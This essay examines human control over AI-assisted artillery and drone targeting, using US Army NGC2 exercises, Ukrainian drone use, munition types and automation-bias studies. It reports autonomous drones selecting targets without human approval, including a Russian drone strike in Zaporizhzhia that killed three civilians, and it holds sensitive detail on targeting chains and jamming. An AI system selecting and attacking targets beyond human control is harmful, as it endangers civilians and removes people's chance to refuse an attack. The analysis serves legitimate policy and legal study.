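Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* describes how a target passes through several staff sections in a US division. Intelligence data first reach a strike cell, whose artillery and intelligence staff vet targets largely by hand. A nominated target then goes to the Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, which manages the airspace and decides what kind of weapon to use. If it chooses artillery, the Fire Control Element picks a unit based on its position and stock of shells. That unit's fire direction cell then receives the target data for its guns.

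Much of this work is done in the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which entered service in 1995. It automates many of the calculations but has to work alongside other programs that hold the map and the intelligence. Andreasen describes soldiers reporting a position by voice or chat, sending a screenshot and then typing the target into AFATDS. Retyping causes delay and can introduce mistakes, but it also makes another person read the coordinates. An army that removes this step should not assume that a second person still reads them.

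The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) is due to replace AFATDS. It is an application within Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), an Army project to run maps, supply records, intelligence and fire control on common data. According to a US Army account of a May 2025 trial, the AXS developers had recently moved from coordination tasks, such as creating a target, to the fire mission itself. A separate program, the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Control Suite, was to handle coordination and conflicts with other forces. In the trial, a mission passed from the coordination program through AFATDS and AXS to a rocket launcher, which went through the firing procedure without launching anything.

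Because of this split, the developers can finish the part that fires before the part that checks for aircraft and friendly forces. The safety of a fast route to the gun depends on its connection to those checks, and the Army held its first exercises with AXS guns before the airspace connection was complete.

The Army's accounts also differ on who makes the final choice. A division fire support sergeant said that at Ivy Mass, a large exercise in May 2026, the fire support officer was to send the mission to the guns (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). In the 25th Infantry Division, according to Soldier Systems Daily, observers send target data to a fire direction centre, where the fire direction officer works out "if, when, and how" to engage. The fire support officer works beside the manoeuvre commander and is better placed to know the purpose of the attack,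 while the fire direction officer knows more about the guns.

### From one gun to a division

The 4th Infantry Division began testing AXS with live shells at Fort Carson, Colorado, in September 2025. In the first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, an observer on a hill sent a digital mission to one M777 howitzer. The division used AFATDS against one target and AXS against another. During checks a few days earlier, soldiers spent more than two hours fixing a fault in how AFATDS counts days, while the AXS gun connected before its crew had finished digging it in. Breaking Defense presents this as early evidence that AXS is faster.

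It is evidence of faster setup. Neither figure measures how long a person took to examine the target or approve the mission. One fault on one day also does not show how AFATDS usually performs. Officials described the exercise as a validation of the system and had not tried to stress it. The crew had no other guns to choose from.

The Ivy Sting 2 test, in November 2025, used three guns, a ground observer and a drone. The division spent a week training recognition software on old vehicles used as range targets. The software then identified one of them as a tank, and that identification generated the fire mission. Ellis described the test at a press briefing, transcribed in the US Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). He said the software had made the unit faster but that he had no measurement of how much.

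The test connected recognition software to a fire mission, whereas earlier demonstrations had shown each part separately. It did not show whether the software could find the right target, because there was only one, the soldiers knew roughly where it was, and no civilian vehicle was parked beside it. Ellis said the division wanted to add more targets and see whether the software could tell them apart.

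A reporter asked whether a human always looked at the target before the decision to fire. Ellis agreed that this was so "today" and added that the work was at an early stage. The software referred some detections to a person for a decision. Even for high-confidence detections, a person looked at the result before targeting continued. Joseph Welch, the Army official leading NGC2, said that soldiers could quickly reject false targets because the software had already shown them where to look. The Army did not say how many targets were false or how many soldiers rejected.

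Welch also said that soldiers' responses to the software's recommendations would help train it. This could make the models better suited to a particular place. But if tired soldiers accept poor recommendations, the training data will label them as good, and the next version may assign higher confidence to the same mistakes. The division would need someone to check a sample of accepted targets later, using better evidence.

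The airspace check was still separate. The Army controlled both the range and the air above it, so the exercise had avoided most of the airspace problem. Welch said the new airspace tools were not yet tied into AXS but would have to be. By May 2026, the 25th Infantry Division had joined sensors, fires and airspace management through one data platform in an exercise across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines, according to DVIDS's *Army and industry align common data baseline*.

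In a later exercise, Ivy Sting 4 in early 2026, an Army howitzer fired at a target using data from the Marine Corps, so the gunners and their officers depended on another service's identification of the target (Breaking Defense, *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise*, 2026). Soldiers in the same exercise had to find a simulated jammer without using a satellite feed and attack it with mortars. Their squadron commander said that they could still follow the battle locally while cut off from the division's cloud, and that their data rejoined the division's afterwards (Defense One, 2026).

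The Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026 brought in two armoured and infantry brigades, support units and a live opposing force. One goal was to shorten the average time from sensor to decision, but Bailey and Walker's account for the Army gives no before-and-after times. Jackson (2026) had reported in *4ID Forges the Future of War* that the exercise would be the division artillery's first assessment of AXS fully integrated with the other NGC2 applications and data. The Army has published little about how that assessment went.

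The clearest published finding from Ivy Mass is that the opposing force had great success when it jammed the division's communications only partly. Soldiers mistook the jamming for an ordinary fault and tried to fix their equipment instead of looking for a jammer, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). An approver could face the same confusion, because a map that is missing the last ten minutes of reports may look normal, whereas a blank map is an obvious warning. The missing reports might include a crew's message that children have come out of the house.

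Project Convergence Capstone 6 followed in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California, with about 10,000 soldiers and more than 90 technologies. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days of observation and dozens of interviews, found that troops valued the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. It also reported overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data troops needed. The missing data matters most for approval, because the approver may not know it is missing.

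The US Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that NGC2 has shortened the chain and let soldiers attack more targets in less time, but it gives no times, error rates or numbers of refused missions. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized", and the Army announced that it was ready to spread NGC2 to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps. The exercises therefore support only the conclusion that the software can pass a target to a gun across a division. No one has published findings on whether the decisions made along the way improved.

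In one experiment at Capstone 6, a small crew in one vehicle directed an uncrewed rocket launcher and an uncrewed resupply vehicle, and made the tactical decisions. An officer quoted in DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence* said that a section chief could in theory run several launchers this way. The chief would be farther from enemy fire, which might allow calmer decisions, but would have to divide their attention among more missions.

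Britain is building Asgard, a network that joins sensors, targeting software and weapons, including attack drones. The British Army tried an early version in Estonia in May 2025, and the government wants a wider "digital targeting web" in 2027. Asgard resembles Delta more than AXS because it is meant to connect many kinds of sensor and weapon, not just replace an artillery program. Less is public about how its users would divide the checks and approvals. How much a British commander controls will depend on that division, which a commander could change without altering the software.

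### How much time the software saves

The most repeated speed claim is that GIS Arta cut the time for Ukrainian fire missions from 20 minutes to less than one. Low (2022), a blog post, puts the time between the request for fire and the pull of the trigger at 30 seconds, down from 20 minutes. Isegoria, also a blog, gives 20 minutes as the typical time to enter coordinates and fire a gun, and treats verifying the target as a further complication. The claim can't readily be traced to a first-hand source, such as a test or mission logs, so it's best treated as an anecdote.

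Xxtomcooperxx makes a similar claim for Kropyva, crediting it with cutting the time to engage an unplanned target by a factor of three, to one minute. That implies an earlier time of three minutes, whereas the claim for the other program starts from 20. The two figures may cover different parts of the mission. The CSIS estimate of how widely Ukrainian artillery uses Kropyva also can't readily be traced to a count. Use may be very wide, but the estimate isn't a measured share.

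A 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to reach a target 25 kilometres away, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. A mission time of less than a minute at long range must therefore start with the crew already in position and end when the gun fires. The same study reports that Russian targeting cycles could take as little as three minutes when the system worked, close to the physical limit, while others took 30 minutes.

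Low's post puts the American time from call to trigger at 5 minutes in the Second World War, 15 in Vietnam and, more recently, an hour. It gives no source for these figures, but attributes the increase to checks for friendly troops and military lawyers' reviews of possible civilian harm. This explanation gives a further reason for caution, because a shorter time doesn't show whether software made those checks faster or the army stopped making them.

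In *Unmanned Aerial Systems as a Catalyst for Artillery Kill Chain Compression*, Havlík, Mušinka and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing on faster targeting lacks numbers. They estimated the length of each stage in five attacks from the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, using the time codes on published videos and their own expert judgement. On average, identifying a target took 15 to 25 seconds, deciding to attack took 20 to 35 seconds, and reaching the target took another 30 to 50 seconds. They put the whole sequence at 60 to 120 seconds.

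These are rough estimates from a selective sample. The researchers required video confirming the target's destruction, which excluded attacks that a commander called off. Several cases also involved armed drones or loitering munitions, which explains how the totals can be shorter than RUSI's limit for guns. The proportions are still useful. The human decision took about a third of the time, so removing it would have saved roughly half a minute. That might matter for a fleeting target, but it would rarely be worth losing the only chance to refuse when the target is a parked truck.

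### Decisions made before the truck appears

Half a minute is enough for an approval only because other people have already made much of the decision. Commanders use priority lists to tell their staff which targets to attack first, and sometimes which to ignore. They set restricted areas where attacks are forbidden or need permission from a higher level. They also delegate engagement authority, usually within limits on the place, the weapon or the expected harm. Software can apply these priorities, restrictions and limits to every target on the map.

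In the farmhouse case, the brigade commander might have ruled that morning that military trucks are a medium priority and that a battery commander may approve attacks on them. The staff might also have required higher approval for any attack within 100 metres of an inhabited building. The truck is 40 metres from the farmhouse, so it should trigger that rule. But suppose a clerk marked the farmhouse as abandoned after an evacuation in March, and the family came back in May. The software will find no inhabited building and will send the mission to the battery commander without a warning.

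The battery commander's screen might then show an enemy truck of medium priority, a gun in range with enough shells, no friendly troops nearby and no restriction. The firing data are ready, and the commander only has to approve or reject the attack, perhaps with one click. This is still a decision, both legally and practically, because a refusal stops the attack. But the brigade commander had already decided that trucks were worth shelling, the drone reviewer had labelled this one "enemy", and the clerk had recorded the house as empty. The battery commander may not know that the reviewer's label and the clerk's record were guesses.

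A staff that decides a few hours in advance can consult lawyers, aerial photographs and people who know the area, and a written restriction applies equally to a tired officer on night duty. Ekelhof's argument that people exercise control throughout the targeting process is persuasive here. Its weakness is that a general rule can only cover situations that someone foresaw. Someone must also notice when the situation has changed and have the power to suspend the rule.

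One of the attacks that Havlík and colleagues studied shows how a standing priority can go wrong. On 30 September 2020, near Papravend, an Azerbaijani sensor picked up what looked like a high-priority air-defence system. The Azerbaijanis attacked at once, without examining the target closely, and spent precision munitions on decoys. The priority was sensible because air defences threatened their aircraft, but it made speed seem more important than a second look. The Armenians had built the decoys expecting the enemy to reason that way. The same haste would endanger a civilian vehicle that happened to resemble a priority target.

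Staff should therefore use a priority to decide what to examine first, not whether to fire. Systems that show the age and origin of each entry would help too. If the battery commander could see "abandoned, recorded in March" beside the house, the obvious response would be to ask the drone crew to check it.

### Approving an area

Even with a correct label and a current map, a single point on the approver's screen can hide the area of uncertainty created by target location error and dispersion.

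Suppose that the coordinates have a typical error of 15 metres along the line between the truck and the farmhouse, and that dispersion along the same line is typically 20 metres. Both are standard deviations invented for this example, and ordinary shells fired from 18 kilometres may spread considerably more. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total is √(15² + 20²), or 25 metres. The house is 40 metres from the truck. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chances are as follows:

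| Where a shell lands | One shell | At least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the near wall, or beyond it | 5% | 23% |
| Less than 20 metres short of the wall, or beyond it | 21% | 60% |

The figures for six shells take into account that all six use the same coordinates and so tend to miss in the same direction. They measure distance along only one line, so some of these shells would pass to the left or right of the building. But a shell can hurt people in a house without hitting it, because blast and fragments travel well beyond the point of impact. The second row matters for this reason, although 20 metres is again only an illustration and not a safe distance.

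An officer who approves six shells at the truck has accepted all of these possibilities. Proportionality and precautions therefore require the officer to consider everyone who may be in the area, including people the camera has not shown. The order in this example has nearly a one-in-four chance of putting at least one shell level with the house or past it, even though the one-in-twenty chance for a single shell might sound tolerable.

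If the drone crew could remove the location error completely, the risk would fall only from 23 per cent to 13 per cent, and the remaining risk would come from dispersion. The officer could reduce it further by ordering fewer shells or a more precise weapon, or by waiting for the truck to drive away from the house. Each choice has a drawback, since guided shells may be scarce and the truck may disappear.

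When a fire mission reaches the approver, it already includes the number of shells, the weapon and the source of the coordinates. Software could use these to draw the likely area of impact on the map, with the farmhouse inside it, before showing the approve button.

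## What can still be changed after firing

An approver can cancel the mission until the gun fires. After that, what anyone can do depends on the munition. The table lists weapons by how much people can influence them after launch, from least to most.

| Munition | What people settle before launch | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | The aim point | Nothing |
| Satellite-guided shell | The coordinates | Normally nothing |
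| Sensor-fuzed shell | The small area it will search | Nothing |
| Drone that searches without a link | The area and the kinds of object to attack | Nothing |
| Laser-guided shell | A rough aim point | Where it lands, within limits |
| Attack drone with last-stage tracking | The area, and sometimes the target | Its target and course, until the link fails |
| Loitering munition under radio control | The area, and sometimes the target | Whether it attacks at all, while the link works |
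| Attack drone on a fibre-optic cable | The area, and sometimes the target | Its target and course until impact, unless the cable breaks |

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that nobody could call back a projectile from the age of the sling until the recent arrival of weapons with communications links. But people choose where an unguided shell will land before firing it, while a drone that searches without a link picks its target after launch.

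### The minute before impact

In the farmhouse case, the battery is 18 kilometres away and a shell takes roughly a minute to arrive. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 500 metres in that time. If the approver last looked at the video some time before the gun fired, even more time passes between that look and the impact.

| Movement | During a 60-second flight | If the last look came 30 seconds before firing |
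|---|---|---|
| Adult walking at 5 km/h | 83 m | 125 m |
| Child running at 10 km/h | 167 m | 250 m |
| Vehicle driving at 30 km/h | 500 m | 750 m |

The truck is 40 metres from the house, a 29-second walk. A farmer could be indoors when the gun fires and reach the truck half a minute before the shell lands. A family car half a kilometre up the lane could also pull up beside it. The commander may have judged the scene correctly at the last look and still hit people who arrived afterwards.

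The drone crew can reduce this risk by checking the lane and the farmyard just before firing. But the commander also wants a close view of the truck, and a camera zoomed in on the truck does not show the lane.

The crew can also watch during the flight and call for the guns to stop, but this stops only shells that have not been fired. Suppose one gun fires six shells at 15-second intervals. Forty seconds after the first shot, the crew sees a child leave the house, and the order to stop takes ten seconds to reach the gun. By then the gun has fired four shells, so the order stops only the last two. If the crew waits until the first shell bursts to call for a stop, the order stops only one. If six guns fire one shell each at the same moment, the order cannot stop any of them.

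A commander can keep more control by firing a single shell and waiting to see it land before ordering the rest. The pause allows a new decision, but it also gives soldiers at the target a minute's warning, so a commander who expects real soldiers there has a reason not to wait.

### Guided shells

A satellite-guided shell steers itself to coordinates that the crew enters before firing. Guidance greatly reduces dispersion but does not reduce target location error. In the earlier farmhouse example, a single shell had about a 5 per cent chance of landing level with the house or beyond it. If guidance cut dispersion from 20 metres to 5, that chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

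Scharre and Horowitz conclude from gains like this that guided weapons have given people more control over force. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, makes the same case in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the target, while modern guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less. They are right that people have more control over where the explosion happens, but satellite guidance gives nobody a later chance to decide whether it should happen. The farmer who walks out to the truck is in as much danger as before.

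The drone crew can redirect a laser-guided shell after firing by moving the laser spot if the truck drives away or someone approaches. The shell can turn only so far in its remaining flight time. Switching off the laser does not cancel the attack, because the shell will still land, and its point of impact may be less predictable. The crew therefore needs to choose empty ground within the shell's reach before it arrives. The crew also needs a clear view, since smoke or low cloud can hide the spot.

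### Shells that search for a vehicle

The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells that pick out a vehicle by themselves. Each carries two submunitions, which are smaller explosive charges with their own sensors. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how they work. The gunners aim the shell at an area, and it releases the submunitions overhead. They spin as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral. If the readings match a stored target profile, the submunition fires a metal slug down at the top of the vehicle, where the armour is usually thinnest. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

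SMArt's sensors measure heat and radar signals. BONUS measures heat and uses a laser to measure shape, and it rejects objects that are too tall, too low or too wide. These checks can protect civilians, because an ordinary shell explodes regardless of what is underneath it. Jenzen-Jones adds that recent models are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles than older ones still in service, whose ability to do so is limited.

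SMArt searches an area of 35,000 square metres. A circle of that size centred on the truck would have a radius of about 106 metres and take in the farmhouse, the yard and anything parked there. Gunners would seldom fire such an expensive shell at a truck, since its makers designed it mainly for tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. But if a tank were hiding in the trees and the gunners chose the farm as the search area, the submunition's sensors would determine which vehicle there it attacked.

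Ukraine has used both shells. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack 155 BONUS In Ukraine* (2023) examines photographs of a BONUS submunition with its markings visible, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use SMArt 155 rounds in Soledar area* reports footage of SMArt from Ukraine's 43rd Artillery Brigade. Videos of strikes are weaker evidence because, according to The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*, most of those from summer 2022 do not clearly show which of the two shells was used. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Starts Using Swedish 155 BONUS Smart Shells via UAVs* reports that Ukrainian crews have since also dropped BONUS from heavy drones.

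Experts disagree about whether sensor-fuzed shells are autonomous weapons. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, separates force applied to a "where and when" from force applied to a "what". An ordinary shell explodes at a place and time that a person chose. A sensor-fuzed shell attacks whatever matches its target profile, as a landmine does, so Article 36 puts it in the same broad class as autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), because the user does not choose the specific object that triggers the strike.

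Scharre and Horowitz count sensor-fuzed weapons as keeping a human in the loop because the attacker launches them at a particular group of tanks. Work explains that the Pentagon calls such weapons "semi-autonomous" for the same reason. He also argues that approving each attack would be impractical. His example is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions, which attack within seconds, so a human approver for each would mean 40 operators. A shell with two submunitions would need only two operators, but they would still have only seconds to decide. Work's example is a good reason not to require approval at that stage, but it does not show that a person selected the vehicle that was attacked.

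The disagreement is about whether choosing a group of targets amounts to choosing each member. This hardly matters if four tanks stand alone in a field, because the commander meant to destroy any of them, but it matters a great deal if a tank and a tractor stand in the same farmyard. By the definition given earlier, the shell is an autonomous weapon in both cases, though it is much easier to use lawfully in the field. The ICRC therefore wants users to assess every strike the weapon might make, including strikes that could result from foreseeable changes after launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that nobody can completely fulfil the legal duty to verify a target at the moment of activation, because the actual target is not yet known.

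The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, has a different concern. Its text, held by the United Nations, exempts some munitions that avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger from unexploded submunitions. To qualify, a munition must meet all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
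- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Jenzen-Jones assesses that SMArt, which carries two submunitions of six to seven kilograms each, falls outside the ban on cluster munitions. The CBU-105 falls under the ban because it carries 40 submunitions of about 3.4 kilograms each. The Armourer's Bench states that BONUS is also outside the ban, but mentions only the number of submunitions and their self-destruction.

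None of the treaty's five conditions for exemption requires a person to choose the vehicle. One condition is that the shell can detect a target, and the ICRC calls the shell autonomous because of this same ability. The two positions are compatible because the treaty was meant to stop weapons from covering whole fields with explosives and leaving duds behind. A government that cites the exemption has answered that concern, but not the concern about human control.

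### When the link to a drone fails

A person flying an attack drone can usually call off the attack much later than a gunner can. If a child walks up to a targeted truck, the operator can pull out of the dive as long as the drone is still sending video and receiving commands. Jamming can cut both. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* summarises a Business Insider interview that describes another cause. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the satellite connection of a drone called the Hornet. The operator can then lose contact with the drone during the dive, when a last look at the target would be most useful.

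Last-stage tracking is a form of terminal guidance that lets the drone finish the attack after the pilot marks a target in the video. The software keeps the target in view and steers towards it. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this help. By then Ukraine had dozens of such systems, some fitted to thousands of drones.

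VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts one attack with a Ukrainian drone called the Bumblebee. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses near the border. Jamming brought down two ordinary attack drones. A third crew then flew the Bumblebee over the site, and the navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map. The pilot locked on and handed control to the drone, which lost contact near the ground but kept going and hit an outer wall.

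People chose that target, and the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. But those people chose a building, and software that tracks a wall does not check whether a civilian has just entered.

How long an attack can't be called off depends on how far the drone is from its target when the link fails. At 100 km/h, a speed chosen for illustration, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. An adult could walk 25 metres in that time, compared with 83 metres during the flight of an ordinary shell, so the scene has less time to change. If the link fails three kilometres out, the drone needs 108 seconds, and the scene has more time to change than it does during a shell's flight. Mex said that his system could adjust to a car when he placed the marker from two or three kilometres away. A pilot who locks on that early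 has more protection against jamming but sees the target less clearly.

The software can also lose the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A Ukrainian drone commander, Heorhii Volkov, told CEPA that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. His operators have to double-check its locks, which they can do only while they have video. Mex's system stores images of objects such as cars and motorcycles, and it can shift the aim from the pilot's mark to an object it recognises. This helps when the mark is slightly off, but if a civilian car is parked next to a military truck, it could put the aim on the wrong vehicle.

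Some experienced Ukrainian pilots see little advantage in handing control to AI. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that AI targeting was still unfinished and worked poorly on vehicles crossing rough ground. In another Euromaidan Press article, a National Guard drone commander called Michael described his unit's tests as inconclusive because the target had to stand out sharply from its background. Developers claimed that 80 per cent of their drones hit the target, but Michael said a skilled pilot with good equipment could do as well.

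These accounts give pilots good reasons to prefer manual control, but they come from a few interviews, and neither man said how many colleagues agreed. Mex had the opposite experience under heavy jamming. Skill matters less when the video feed cuts out, and a new pilot may gain more from tracking than an expert does. The Kyiv Independent describes tracking as fairly standard on small first-person-view drones, so many crews evidently find it worth having.

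Fibre-optic drones can withstand jamming without relying on automation. Commands and video travel along a thin cable that the drone unwinds behind it, which jamming cannot block, so the pilot can steer until impact and keeps the last chance to call off the strike. The cable limits the drone's range and can break. Volkov's unit uses AI-assisted drones, but CEPA reports that the simpler fibre-optic ones still dominate the battlefield.

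### Drones that choose their own targets

Decades ago, the US military developed a drone-like weapon that searched for targets, but decided not to field it. LOCAAS, begun after the 1991 Gulf War, was meant to find mobile missile launchers. Work writes that it could search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its stored signatures. Its search area was about 4,600 times the size of SMArt's. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high. A radio link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

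Reports that drones in Ukraine now attack in this way rest on very different kinds of evidence, the weakest being manufacturers' claims. Saker, the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone, told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator's approval, but outsiders cannot check from such a statement who or what selected each target. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up announced the first "autonomous missions" of its GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two smaller attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War judged its real degree of autonomy unclear. A drone can fly a mission without a pilot and still attack a target that a person picked beforehand.

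McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, described strikes in Crimea with a drone that could select targets without contact with a pilot, though it was not in mass production. Fedorov had reason to know, and his statement is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's position that a human makes every decision to strike. But the drone may not have used this ability in those strikes. McAuliffe raises a related doubt about quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut, because people may have programmed their targets in advance.

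Statements about enemy weapons need the same caution. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described Russian drones flying in groups of two to six. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the drones reportedly found, classified and selected targets without asking an operator to authorise the strike, and Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. The institute presents this as a report, not as something it has confirmed.

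The evidence for the Lancet's automatic targeting is weaker than its reputation suggests. Footage shows it locking on to vehicles and sometimes losing them, and in February 2024 Western experts questioned how reliably it recognised objects. A video of a successful strike cannot show whether a person or the software selected the vehicle, because the last few seconds look the same either way.

Wreckage can help show whether a drone could still be controlled after launch. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drones found an Nvidia computer running recognition software, and McAuliffe writes that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. Without it, nobody could have approved or cancelled the attack after launch. The recognition software makes it more likely that the drone searched for its own target, but it could also have flown to fixed coordinates. To tell which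 it did, investigators would need to know what the software was set to look for and what it did on that flight.

The strongest published case is a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), summarising The New York Times, reports that a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall and that its debris killed three civilians. One of them was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators recovered an Nvidia module with object-recognition code they could read because it was unencrypted. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that drones recovered from this and other strikes in the region had no communication antennas.

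The investigators concluded that people had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the software had then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The tanks are an inference, since the drone hit a wall. The investigators had physical evidence and readable code, so their account is much better supported than a press release, but they belong to one side in the war. If their account is right, people had already made the larger choice, to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, before the software chose what to hit there.

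Such drones are still a small part of the war. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own, and McAuliffe estimates that drones with any AI guidance make up a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, expects operators to remain necessary for years. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. He also described a compromise in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone searches for the target itself if contact is lost.

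In the farmhouse case, the crew could send a drone to look for military trucks among the fields. If the drone lost its link on arrival, they could not stop it when the child came out of the house, and might not know which truck it had found. They could influence the attack only through the limits they had already set on where the drone could search, for how long and for what. One of the main disputes about meaningful human control is whether such limits are enough.

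## How well people check what the software proposes

A human check protects the family in the farmhouse only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as when a reviewer publishes "enemy truck" because the software suggested it, although a milk tank is plainly visible on the back. It can also lead them not to act, as when a battery commander never asks about the house because the software gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. A crew might dismiss a correct alert that someone is standing in the yard.

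### Experiments with aircraft, drones and faces

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

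People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who got every practice round right also switched less often than those who got none right, 18 per cent of the time compared with more than 25 per cent.

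Switching was sometimes right, because the advice was correct about half the time. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart is unlikely to do much worse by taking advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to software than of how often a competent reviewer would miss its errors.

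In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated an earlier survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates do not count people whose first answer already matched the AI's mistake.

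The cadets' training may explain the difference between them and the public, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The researchers also surveyed the cadets three years after the public, and the cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 per cent. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, which makes skill alone a less likely explanation.

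The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. It describes these trials as cases where the AI contradicted the participant. Yet the public sample has 1,592 of them, about the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

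Algorithm aversion, or reluctance to trust software, can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that people deferred far more in a simulated drone mission (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, after which participants identified the image again and chose whether to fire a missile. When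 the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

This rate is not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent because it covers only cases of disagreement. The cadets could check the advice against the picture, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second, a difference that matters for targeting. Although Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedure, it most resembles the situation of an approver who has a label and a recommendation but no evidence to check them against.

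Time pressure has a similar effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help improved their accuracy at every viewing time, and most at 2 seconds. But when the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at every viewing time.

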